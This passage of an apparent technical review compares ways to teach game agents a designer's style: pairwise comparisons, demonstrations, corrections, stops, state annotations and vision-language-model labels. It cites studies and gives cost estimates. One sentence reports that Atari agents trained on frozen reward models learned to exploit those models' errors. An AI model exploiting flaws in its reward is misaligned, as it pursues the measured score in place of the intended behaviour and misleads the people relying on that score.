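The researchers assume that such an extra ordering exists, which excludes maps so simple that two kinds of input produce the same inequalities. They also assume that people compare clips by total reward. The advantage over corrections comes entirely from clips with different starting points. Knox and colleagues' work suggests that people judge some of these clips, such as those of the agent pulling away from the wall, by something other than total reward, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

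The proofs don't establish how many comparisons it takes to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 20 inputs, with 100 random samples for each budget. Demonstrations stayed ahead throughout, though comparisons came close from about 15 inputs. Corrections and stops levelled off much earlier, because new ones mostly ruled out the same things as earlier ones.

Jeon and colleagues had found that comparisons overtook demonstrations sooner. They simulated ten rounds of questions on 25-by-25 grids with three features and averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations ruled out many possible rewards at first and then almost no more, while comparisons started slowly but eventually ruled out more. The results probably differ because Jeon and colleagues' algorithm searched for the most informative question each time, whereas Larian and colleagues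 drew comparisons at random. With a design tool that chooses its pairs well, comparisons might therefore overtake demonstrations within a session of ordinary length.

The choice of pairs also affects how much the agent can learn from comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses how accurately n noisy comparisons can determine separate scores for d items. Comparing every item with a single reference item, or spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs, gives a squared error that grows in proportion to d²/n. Comparing each item only with the next one in a chain gives a squared error that grows at least as fast as d³/n, because the uncertainty accumulates from link to link. A designer who compares each new version of an agent only with the previous version creates such a chain. Comparing every version with the same reference clip would avoid this accumulation without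 adding questions.

### Why one map may not be enough

Some ambiguity remains however many inputs the designer gives. Suppose that on a second map every extra 10 centimetres from the wall slows the agent by 0.1 metres per second, and the agent can't otherwise change its speed. With the true weights of 1 for distance and −1 for speed, a route half a metre farther from the wall scores one point more, half from the distance and half from the lower speed. A reward with weights of 0 and −2 gives no value to distance from the wall, but it also scores that route one point higher. The difference in score between any two routes on this map is the same under both rewards, so no comparison or demonstration there can distinguish them.

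On a third map, the agent can creep 10 centimetres from the wall at 0.3 metres per second or walk down the middle, a metre from the wall, at 1 metre per second. The true reward is −0.2 for creeping and 0 for the middle, so the middle is better. The reward that ignores walls is −0.6 for creeping and −2 for the middle, so an agent trained on it creeps along the wall.

Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second map allows trajectories to differ in a way that is impossible on the first, some wrong reward fits all possible inputs from the first map but fails on the second. They construct this reward by changing the true weights in a way that leaves the difference in reward between any two trajectories on the first map the same. In the example, this means subtracting 1 from both weights. They also worked out which rewards remained possible on 200 random layouts of six cells each.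 Even with every optimal demonstration, the possible weights formed a thin wedge on some layouts and covered a wide range on others.

Not all of this ambiguity is harmful. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that it doesn't matter which of several rewards an algorithm learns if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. For instance, if an agent is trained only on the learned reward, doubling that reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the size of a style reward does matter, because training adds it to the task reward. Doubling it doubles how much task performance the agent will give up for the style, and even error-free comparisons of style can't show which size is right.

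Larian and colleagues tested how much a good choice of maps helps. Their algorithm first selects maps that together can produce all the available inequalities, then selects inputs on those maps. They tried it on 50 grid maps and on 50 maps of a simple game with lava, setting ten maps aside each time to test the learned reward. With any of the four kinds of input, agents trained on the learned rewards behaved optimally on the unseen grid maps and nearly optimally in the lava game. The same number of randomly chosen inputs gave worse results. The algorithm needed the fewest maps for demonstrations (about four on the grids and six in the lava game) and as many as 12 for stops in the lava game.

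When inputs were chosen at random in the lava game, though, stops worked better than comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while two random clips rarely differed in how much the agent touched it. A kind of input that is weaker in theory can therefore be more useful if it gives information about the feature that matters.

These results come from an ideal teacher that never made a mistake. The algorithm also chose maps and inputs using the true weights, which a designer with only a feel for the style doesn't know. The reward was a weighted sum of known features. A neural reward model has to learn the features as well as their weights, so it needs more inputs than these small examples suggest. The lesson about maps still applies, and a game designer can build a small test level with room to move quickly or slowly at any distance from a wall.

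### What a score for a single state could add

Larian and colleagues did not study state annotation. The derivation here is an extension of their assumptions to it, not one of their results.

Suppose the style reward of a state is a weighted sum of d features, and the designer can give the exact reward of any state. Each score is then an equation with d unknown weights. Scores for d states are enough to find all the weights, provided that no state's features are a combination of the others'. With the cautious agent, d is 2. Suppose the designer gives −0.8 to a state 0.2 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second, and −0.6 to a state 1 metre from the wall at 1.6 metres per second:

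0.2w_d + 1.0w_s = −0.8

1.0w_d + 1.6w_s = −0.6

The only solution is w_d = 1 and w_s = −1. The two labels determine the reward completely, including its scale, which no number of error-free comparisons could reveal. If the second state had been 0.4 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, its label would have added no information, because its equation would have been double the first.

Exact scores can resolve the ambiguity even on the map where distance and speed always change together. A state 0.2 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second has a true reward of −0.8, but the reward that ignores walls gives it −2. This works only if zero has a fixed meaning. If each designer may place zero anywhere, its position is another unknown, so the designer needs d + 1 suitable states. No set of states on that map is suitable, because only the differences between scores are then informative.

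Labels of "good" and "bad" contain far less information. If "bad" means a reward below zero, calling the first state bad establishes only that 0.2w_d + w_s < 0. That rules out half of the directions, as one comparison can. Each further label can at best halve what remains, so narrowing 360 degrees to less than one takes at least nine labels. A curve that a designer sketches over a recording gives an intermediate amount of information. If the algorithm uses only the order of the curve's heights, each pair of frames works like a comparison between two states.

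Small scoring errors can also remove the advantage of exact scores. If the designer is 0.2 too generous with the first state and 0.2 too strict with the second, the equations give w_d = 0.24 and w_s = −0.65. The agent would then put much more weight on moving slowly than on avoiding walls, although the designer values both equally. Extra labels would average out random errors, but not a consistent bias.

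Comparisons can be more informative than scores, because people don't necessarily compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. This is true even though anybody who has two scores can work out which is higher. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) describes experiments on a variety of tasks in which single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons. A score out of 100 can carry far more information than a choice between two options, but comparisons gave the more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough.

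### Six kinds of input in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested neural reward models on ten simulated tasks: six with walking or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars on roads. A program produced six kinds of input:

- ratings of clips from 1 to 10
- comparisons of clips
- demonstrations
- corrections
- "descriptions", which score a group of similar states and actions
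- comparisons between two such groups

For each kind of input, the researchers generated either 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups, trained a reward model on them and then trained agents on the reward model. The two kinds of input about groups generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as the swimming robot, for which demonstrations worked best.

This result supports labelling states less strongly than it appears to, because the simulation favours descriptions, the closest of the six to a state annotation. The program sorted the recorded states and actions into groups, averaged each group's features and used the group's average true reward as its label, so the reward model received the correct answer for each small region almost directly. A rating reduced the total reward of a whole clip to one of ten numbers, and the model had to learn how to divide that total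 among up to 50 steps. Descriptions would also be hard to collect from people, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge. A person would have to look at a group before scoring it, and the average of many postures may not be a posture that any robot can take.

It is uncertain how much human error would change the ranking. Kharyal and colleagues found that agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than agents trained on people's ratings, so simulations can be a fair guide for ratings. There is no such check for descriptions. Also, if the ranking can change between five inputs and an unlimited number, a ranking based on 10,000 inputs may not hold for a designer who gives 50.

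Demonstrations were at a disadvantage in the simulation. No perfect player was available, so they came from agents that the team had trained on the true reward. These agents varied widely in performance. Five training runs for one walking robot ended with scores from about 3,100 to 5,900, and the team kept the best four. The program started the agents from saved states and kept the most successful attempt. The reward model then learned only that this attempt was better than random behaviour, not that it was the best of all possible trajectories. It therefore lacked most of the inequalities that made demonstrations so informative for Larian and colleagues.

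*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses the stronger interpretation, in which each demonstrated action is probably close to the best one available. Its simulations cover comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. Scores can exceed 100 because an agent trained on the true reward isn't perfect.

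| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 |

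Each kind of input was best on at least one task. The table doesn't measure information per input, because the amounts were unequal. On the grids, for example, the algorithm received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops or one demonstration. A single demonstration could still compete with the other inputs, which agrees with Larian and colleagues' result for small budgets.

Baur and colleagues also mapped the rewards the algorithm inferred on a grid. Demonstrations gave it confident estimates along the demonstrated path but left large areas uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the map but sometimes led the algorithm to assign high rewards to places the agent just passed through often. Ratings identified the goal and little around it, while stops marked the bad areas without indicating where to go instead.

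The two simulations seem to disagree about how much errors in demonstrations matter. In Metz and colleagues' tests, noise did the least damage to reward models trained on descriptions and more to those trained on ratings and comparisons. Models trained on demonstrations were less accurate to begin with, but noise had little effect on them. When Baur and colleagues made the input noisier than the algorithm assumes, the agent's score fell most with demonstrations, from 80.4 to 15.0 on the grid with a cliff and from 95.0 to 9.9 on the grid with a rare reward. With ratings, it fell from 41.1 to 29.6 and from 58.8 to 30.0.

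The two methods interpret demonstrations differently, which probably explains the disagreement. Metz and colleagues' method treated a demonstration as better than random behaviour, which is true even of a clumsy one. Baur and colleagues' algorithm treated each demonstrated action as better than all the alternatives, so a clumsy action counted against better ones. This assumption makes a single demonstration very informative, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. A designer who plays badly is therefore better off with an algorithm that assumes less about demonstrations, even though it will need more demonstrations.

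Metz and colleagues also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the agent trained on it. For a four-legged robot, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but the agents fell short of the experts. For a humanoid, the correlation was lower, but some agents came close to them. One reason is that different rewards can make the same behaviour best, as Skalse and colleagues' analysis implies. Another is that the researchers measured accuracy on recorded clips, while training can take the agent to states that no clip contains. A designer therefore can't judge a style reward by how well it predicts held-back answers.

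All these simulations start from a true reward and measure how much of it the algorithm recovers. But in their earlier survey of human feedback, Metz and colleagues note that a true reward may not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent standards, such as aesthetic ones. Style may be such a case, because a designer may decide what "boisterous" means only while watching the clips. An input that quickly narrows the possible rewards could then fix the style before the designer has decided what it should be.

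## What each method costs the people who use it

No published study seems to have had designers specify the same style through comparisons, demonstrations and state annotations. The evidence on time and effort comes from people who taught robots or simple game agents, usually to do a task the researchers had chosen. These studies can show how long an answer takes and how hard it is to give, but not which method best conveys a style that only the designer has in mind, because the researchers generally told participants what good behaviour looked like.

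### How hard each kind of answer is to give

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) makes the broadest comparison. Half of its 144 online participants worked with Lunar Lander and gave four kinds of input, five times each. They flew a landing themselves, rated a video of a landing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and moved two sliders to select the best part of one video. Throughout, they also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, so that slower reactions would indicate which kinds of input demanded more attention.

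Selecting the best part of a video took the longest, and participants found it the most effortful and the most frustrating. Choosing between two videos also took longer than flying a landing or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and participants were less confident in their choices. They liked flying best. However, they reacted to the pink circle more slowly while flying than while giving thumbs, though they didn't rate flying as more effortful.

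This is discouraging for state annotation, since selecting part of a video is the closest of the four to it. But finding the best part means comparing every stretch with every other, and a failed landing may have no good part at all. A designer who marks scraping, by contrast, only has to notice it. The good result for flying is also limited, because the study measured how people felt about their answers and did not train agents on them. When Rahtz and colleagues trained an agent on a person's flying in the same game, the agent often crashed.

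The ranking also depended on the task. The other 72 participants, who captioned images, liked giving thumbs best and ranked writing their own captions third. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise concludes that the best kind of feedback may depend on the task, the user and the agent, and may change as the agent learns.

The clearest burden of demonstrating to a robot is physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared 12 people who chose between simulated movements of a robot arm with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected an arm by pushing it. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for pushing. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for pushing, a difference that was not statistically significant, and without physical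 demand the averages were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. A designer using a game controller doesn't have to push anything heavy, so choosing clips may feel no easier than playing. With groups this small, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The same researchers found a simple way to make comparisons easier. Before some sets of questions, they told participants which feature the algorithm was uncertain about, such as the distance from a laptop, and asked them to focus on it. This lowered participants' workload and improved the reward learned from ten questions, but they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature, and another had liked balancing the features without guidance. Designers may well prefer that too, since a style is often a balance of several traits.

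### How long an answer takes

Published times for a single comparison differ about tenfold. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds, but their clips lasted only one or two seconds. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared vibration signals and took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average to make 40 comparisons, or 19 seconds each, including replays. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos to compare ways for a kitchen robot to behave. They made about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or one every 44 seconds, before the researchers stopped them to prevent extreme fatigue. A game designer would probably be faster than that, but would still need more than five seconds to judge a style that takes ten seconds to appear.

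The participants in the kitchen study also tried two alternatives. A questionnaire, in which they chose levels for the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them, took 4 minutes and 10 seconds. Commenting freely on the video took 6 minutes and 16 seconds, and they found it much less of a burden than comparing. The comparison method required 153 comparisons, which is unusually many, so the study isn't evidence against methods that choose their questions well. But it does show that comparisons waste people's time when they can name the relevant settings. A designer who only wants a guard to walk more slowly and keep farther from the player can choose those settings from a menu without training a reward model.

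Letting people search for good behaviour themselves can also be quick. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot. They took 27 seconds to answer each of the system's questions. When they instead searched through possible behaviours and tried the appealing ones on the robot, each try took nine seconds. They spent more total time searching (654 seconds, against 415 for the questions), but they tried about 73 behaviours and answered only 15 questions. Searching would suit a designer who doesn't yet know what the style should look like, and the algorithm can learn from which behaviours the designer stops to try.

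Another way to save time is to show many clips at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface for comparing groups of clips against one for comparing pairs. Ten experts spent 21 minutes with each. They gave 87% more preferences with the group interface, and in seven of the ten sessions the resulting policy was better. The experts applied a rule the researchers had given them, with the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker. Judging a group of clips for "boisterousness" would probably be slower.

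### What people use when they can choose

Some interfaces offer several kinds of input. RLHF-Blender lets people give ratings with a slider, drag clips into order, and provide corrections, demonstrations and descriptions. Metz and colleagues built it because researchers had done little systematic work on how people use different kinds of feedback.

In *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning* (Beierling and Vollmer, 2024), 33 people taught a robot arm to play minigolf. Fifteen of them could only choose between pairs of movements, over 40 rounds. The other 18 could also mark a movement as especially good or bad, guide the arm through a demonstration, save a good version to return to later, and use sliders to set the robot's speed and how much it experimented. This second group's robots hit the hole significantly more often, and its members were more satisfied with the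 system (4.2 out of 5, against 3.3). Their robots first hit the hole after about 18 attempts, compared with 35 for the first group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Demonstrations made up only 0.67% of this group's interactions, and three quarters of its members never gave one. The count understates their influence, because a single demonstration replaced everything the person had taught the robot so far. This may also have made people reluctant to give one late in the session. By contrast, 94% used the speed slider, and they rated it among the easiest controls. The robot didn't have to learn anything from the slider, because the software just sped up or slowed down the finished movement. A style tool could do the same with any trait that an engineer can expose as a setting. The reward model then can't confuse speed with distance from the wall, because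 it no longer has to learn speed.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, fixed the number of inputs instead. Fifteen people each taught a robot arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to a table, with four algorithms in turn. Each algorithm received six inputs:

- Behavioural cloning and an adversarial method received six demonstrations each.
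- A method developed for Atari games received two demonstrations and four preferences.
- The team's own method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences.

The team's method came closer to the intended behaviour than all three others on one task. On the other two tasks, it came closer than the adversarial and Atari methods. Participants found none of the four methods significantly easier or harder to give feedback with. The study can't isolate the effect of the inputs because the algorithm changed too.

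In the user study, teaching the robot and waiting for it to learn took about 10 minutes with the team's method and with cloning, but more than 15 with the other two methods, which needed reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that this wait influenced which methods people preferred. In the two conditions with six demonstrations, participants could also correct part of a movement. Everybody chose to demonstrate the whole movement again, because after two demonstrations the robot was still too far from what they wanted for a correction to save effort.

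### An estimate for one style

The table estimates the work needed to give one new style to a game character that can already do its task. The estimates are for 50 comparisons, ten good 30-second demonstrations plus ten discarded attempts, or annotations on ten 30-second clips. The engineer's time is a guess because no study has measured it, and it assumes the game can already replay recordings.

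| Cost | Comparisons | Demonstrations | State annotations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's time | 4 to 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes for sparse marks, 15 to 90 for sketched curves | Assumed amounts, with published speeds for comparisons and sketches and estimated speeds for the rest |
| Skill at playing | None | Enough to act out the style | None | Follows from the method |
| Interface to build | Two video players and three buttons | A recorder, plus controls if players can't steer the character | A video timeline with marks or a curve | Follows from the method |
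| Engineer's time | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days, or weeks if the character needs new controls | About a week | Guess |
| Computing time per revision | Hours | 1 to 13 minutes for cloning, hours with reinforcement learning | Hours | Cloning measured at Electronic Arts, "hours" reported by Microsoft Research for its own training runs |

The designer's work takes up a small part of the total time. If the designer makes the 50 comparisons in five rounds of ten, and each round of training takes three hours, the designer works for at most 16 minutes but waits for 15 hours, or about two working days. Five rounds of cloning would take about an hour of training even at the slowest measured speed. Demonstrations therefore take the least time when the designer can play the style and a cloned agent is good enough. When only reinforcement learning will do, shortening the training runs or reducing their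 number would save far more time than taking a few seconds off each comparison.

One way to avoid the wait is to let a language model interpret the demonstration. In *Demonstration of MANA* (Tahmasbi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a developer controls a character in the building game Minecraft for about two minutes while the software logs each action and the creatures and objects nearby. A language model then writes a description of the character's personality and a set of rules for when to attack, flee or build. These control the character without any reinforcement learning. One character learned to hunt, and another learned to hide in a shelter at night.

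The developers chose these two examples themselves and have not reported a user study. The rules are readable, so a designer could check them before the character acts. But the model fills in what the demonstration leaves out. After the developer had made the hunter kill pigs without saying a word, the model gave it a rule to ignore hostile monsters and carry on with its task. In conversation, the character said it was not vegan. Both guesses are plausible, but a designer might have wanted the hunter to run from monsters.

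### Letting a model judge the clips

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also replace the designer as the judge of clips. The designer describes the style in writing, and the model picks the image or clip that fits it better. RL-VLM-F (2024) trains a reward model on these choices in the same way as on a person's. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) builds on that method by training two reward models, one that scores the current image and one that scores whether it improves on the previous image. These correspond roughly to a designer's reward and advantage labels. A vision-language model can also rank several images at once, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* found such rankings competitive as training data.

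Using a model to judge the comparisons saves more time when a style needs more of them. A model could do all of the roughly five hours of judging that went into each of Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents. For a simple trait that needs 50 comparisons, it would save the designer at most about 15 minutes.

The designer would also have to check whether the model applies the description as intended. If the designer judges 50 of the same pairs and agrees with the model on 40, the true rate of agreement is probably between 69% and 91%. The same number of judgements was enough to train Microsoft's navigation agent in its style directly. A vision-language model is therefore worth using mainly for complex styles, or when a studio needs many styles and the same model has proved reliable on similar ones.

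Some training methods allow for mistakes in a model's labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lets the vision language model answer "no preference" and discusses a loss that suits unreliable labels better than the usual −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the label. The alternative loss is 1 − P. If P is only 1%, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two clips' scores has magnitude 0.99 with the usual loss, but 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, with the alternative. An absurd label therefore does very little damage, but a correct label that contradicts the rest, such as one showing that a stealthy guard should sometimes run, also has very little effect.

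If the model consistently misinterprets the designer's description when it labels clips, no choice of loss can correct the error. For example, the designer might write "moves stealthily, close to walls", and the model might label every clip in which the agent scrapes along the wall as preferred. Training on ten thousand of these labels would reinforce the scraping more than training on fifty. A designer watching the clips would have rejected the scraping immediately, even without having thought to exclude it in the description.

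The main loss of control comes from having to put the style into words. Comparisons spare the designer from describing the style, but a vision-language model requires a description, in ordinary language instead of mathematics. In *Just Like This*, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026) measured how limiting words can be. Twelve people had to make objects in a virtual castle move like examples on a screen. Using speech alone, they declared 47% of the trials finished, even though they could see the movement they were trying to describe. That rose to 89% when they could also point, show sizes with their hands and act out the movement. The study did not establish that the finished movements were more accurate, and it tested all the hand inputs together, so acting out the movement may account for only part of the gain.

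Even a good description can mean different things to different people. In *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion* (2022), users taught a simulated vacuum robot to express emotions by labelling two rounds of 20 runs each. Robots trained by different users moved quite differently for the same emotion, and the researchers found each version justifiable. A vision-language model's interpretation of "cheerful" may likewise be reasonable but differ from the designer's.

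A single image may show whether a robot has finished a task, but it can't show hesitation or rhythm. A studio that uses a model to judge style should therefore give it whole clips, or at least sequences of frames.

The designer can keep some control by judging the doubtful cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) starts with a kind of vision-language model that takes less computation to run. The model converts images and text into lists of numbers and scores an image by how closely its list matches the description's. These scores provide the first preference labels. The method then sends selected pairs to an "oracle", a trusted judge that can be consulted only sparingly, and uses the answers to train the reward model and adjust the vision-language model. If the designer is the oracle, a few dozen judgements could correct how the model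 scores "stealthy" and improve thousands of later labels.

Unlike a record of clicks, a written description is something the designer can edit. If "close to walls" makes the agent scrape them, the designer can add "without touching them" and have the model relabel every stored clip instead of watching the clips again. The agent still has to be retrained, and a new version of the vision-language model may produce different labels from the same description, so the studio should store the wording and the model version with each set of labels.

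## Using several methods in sequence

A designer can use one method to get the agent roughly right and another to refine it, usually demonstrations first and then comparisons. Demonstrations get the agent to start producing new behaviour, and the designer can then compare clips of it to select the best versions. If comparisons come first, the early clips may all lack the desired style, as they did for the users who could only compare hovering spacecraft.

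### Why demonstrations usually come first

Collecting demonstrations before asking any questions also lets an algorithm learn the most, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. The algorithm can use information from the demonstrations to select better questions. Delaying a demonstration has no such benefit, because the algorithm can't control what the demonstration will contain.

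For example, with the cautious agent's three routes, demonstrating the middle route makes an earlier comparison between that route and the wall route redundant. If the demonstration comes first, the algorithm can select a comparison between the other two routes instead, which narrows the range of remaining directions from 45 degrees to 27.

Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm also ends the session when the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it. It avoids questions that people can't answer. For example, if a car might merge at any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour, asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would in theory halve the range, but nobody could see the difference.

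*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) first clones the demonstrations, then defines a region around the cloned policy that very probably contains the demonstrator's policy. The agent uses comparisons to search only within this region. The region's radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it and leave less to search using comparisons. In simulated tasks, the agent lost less reward while learning than with cloning or comparisons alone.

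The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the agent should. In Basu and colleagues' study, drivers preferred a more defensive style than their own, and that style might lie outside the boundary. If it did, more demonstrations would make the problem worse by tightening the boundary around the wrong style. The guarantee is also weaker if the demonstrator rarely visits some states, which is a problem for a style that depends on an occasional gesture.

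### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) was the first large test of this sequence and extended Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games. An expert game tester recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. It then trained on a reward learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, while an extra term in its loss kept pulling it towards the recorded actions. In most experiments, a program chose between the clips using the game's score, which the agent never saw.

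Combining demonstrations with comparisons produced better agents than demonstrations alone in every game except Private Eye. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that explores at random hardly ever scores, so judges have almost no basis for preferring one clip to another. In Q*bert, demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons gave a better agent than 6,800 comparisons alone. The team assumes 750 answers per hour, so this saves more than seven hours of judging. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and a single recorded episode was often enough for a clear improvement.

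In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on comparisons alone scored about 1,600 points, but one that also used demonstrations scored about 1,200. The expert who gave the demonstrations averaged 641. When the team gradually removed the pressure to imitate the demonstrations, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A designer should therefore keep the demonstrations in training only while they look better than the agent's own runs.

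The same caution applies to labelling comparisons automatically. The team paired clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which turned 500 pairs into 1,000 extra comparisons without taking any human time. These labels helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best trick, sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

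Contractors judged the comparisons in some experiments and made mistakes in 5% to 10% of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also tried to guide the agent by marking down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. They preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and it got stuck repeating fruitless movements. These failures suggest that a designer who can demonstrate the new behaviour should do so, although Christiano and colleagues had trained a robot to do a backflip by rewarding small steps towards it.

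The comparisons had to continue while the agent trained, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. When the team froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, the agents in three games learned to exploit the models' errors.

### One target out of three in *Bleeding Edge*

Microsoft Research later tried a longer sequence of methods in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial team combat game released in 2020 (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024). At the start of a match, each player appears at one of four points on a small island and runs for about ten seconds to one of three pads, which launch players onto the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad, seeing only the screen image and acting only through the buttons and sticks of a gamepad.

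The researchers first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. In 1,000 test runs, it reached one of three pads 56% of the time, usually the middle one. They then trained it further on 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad, all with the same character. After this, it reached a pad 89% of the time, and its runs were spread more evenly among the three.

The thousands of hours still mattered, as an agent trained only on the 300 selected runs failed about twice as often. If it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind, a situation that none of the selected runs contained. The team saw the other agent turn round and try again. Ordinary players make mistakes and recover from them, so their recordings contain examples of recovery that a careful demonstrator leaves out.

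The agent then produced 2,400 runs for the preference stage, 1,000 for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A program generated the preferences by ranking runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, and those above runs that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher. The reward model reused the agent's network, which had already learned to interpret the screen, and it predicted over 90% of the test preferences after training on about 100 comparisons. Since the program compared every run in a set with every other, 100 comparisons required only about 15 runs.

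The agent then practised for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, with the reward model scoring each complete run. It learned to reach the left pad consistently, but its success rate on the right pad levelled off near 40%, even though that task looks equally hard.

The cause was the starting positions. The agent's earlier runs to the left pad had begun fairly evenly at all four points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad had begun at the right-hand points. Half of the practice runs started at the right-hand points, and the agent almost never reached the right pad from them, so there was hardly any success to reinforce. An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand points and always failed from the right-hand ones would have scored 50%.

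Training on the 300 selected runs had made the agent competent, but it had also contributed to the problem by making the agent's routes less varied, which removed behaviour that the next step needed. When the team skipped this training and applied the reward models to the original agent, the results for the two pads were more alike, but the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

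To fix this, the team tuned the agent on preferred runs before the reinforcement learning. The reward model scored the recorded runs, and the agent learned to imitate the highest-scoring 20%. It then went to the right pad often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour. With the reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, the largest number used, the agent eventually reached the right pad in nearly every run within the same training budget.

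This experiment used synthetic preferences, free of mistakes, instead of a designer's answers. They were also about the agent's destination, which is much easier to judge than how it gets there. The team estimates that a person could make 100 such comparisons in under an hour, but the accuracy with a designer's answers about stealth could be much lower. The problem with the starting positions doesn't depend on who answers. The 89% success rate didn't show it, so a designer should check the agent's range separately for each starting point. The selected runs could also be balanced in advance, with 25 of the 300 runs for each combination of the three pads and four starting points.

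### One demonstration and a few questions

Few designers have thousands of hours of recordings for a new character, but a single demonstration can already help. DemPref, the method in Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. At first every set of weights w is equally likely. After a demonstration, the probability of each set is proportional to

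e^(β w·Φ),

where Φ contains the totals of the features along the demonstration and β is the person's reliability, as in Jeon and colleagues' model. The algorithm then chooses comparisons that should remove as many of the remaining weights as possible.

In simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on a robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, because several poor recordings led the algorithm to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

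The researchers also tried keeping the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it together with two new trajectories, and the best of the three goes into the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In Lunar Lander, 10 such questions starting from a poor demonstration achieved as much as about 20 ordinary ones. A design tool could easily do the same, which would guarantee that every question includes at least one clip somewhere near the style.

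Fifteen people tried DemPref, without this addition, by teaching a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and significantly more of them would choose that system again. Several had found the arm hard to steer with a keyboard, so the smaller number of demonstrations may have contributed as much to the result as the comparisons did.

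Some robots trained on demonstrations alone had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they didn't reach for the target when the block stood closer to them in the test. Adding comparisons reduced this problem. But participants did not find the combined system easier to use, and several complained about the wait while it generated each question. The wait was about 45 seconds per question, or about 11 minutes for fifteen questions. A game tool that picks pairs from stored clips would avoid most of this waiting.

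### Putting all the input into one ordering

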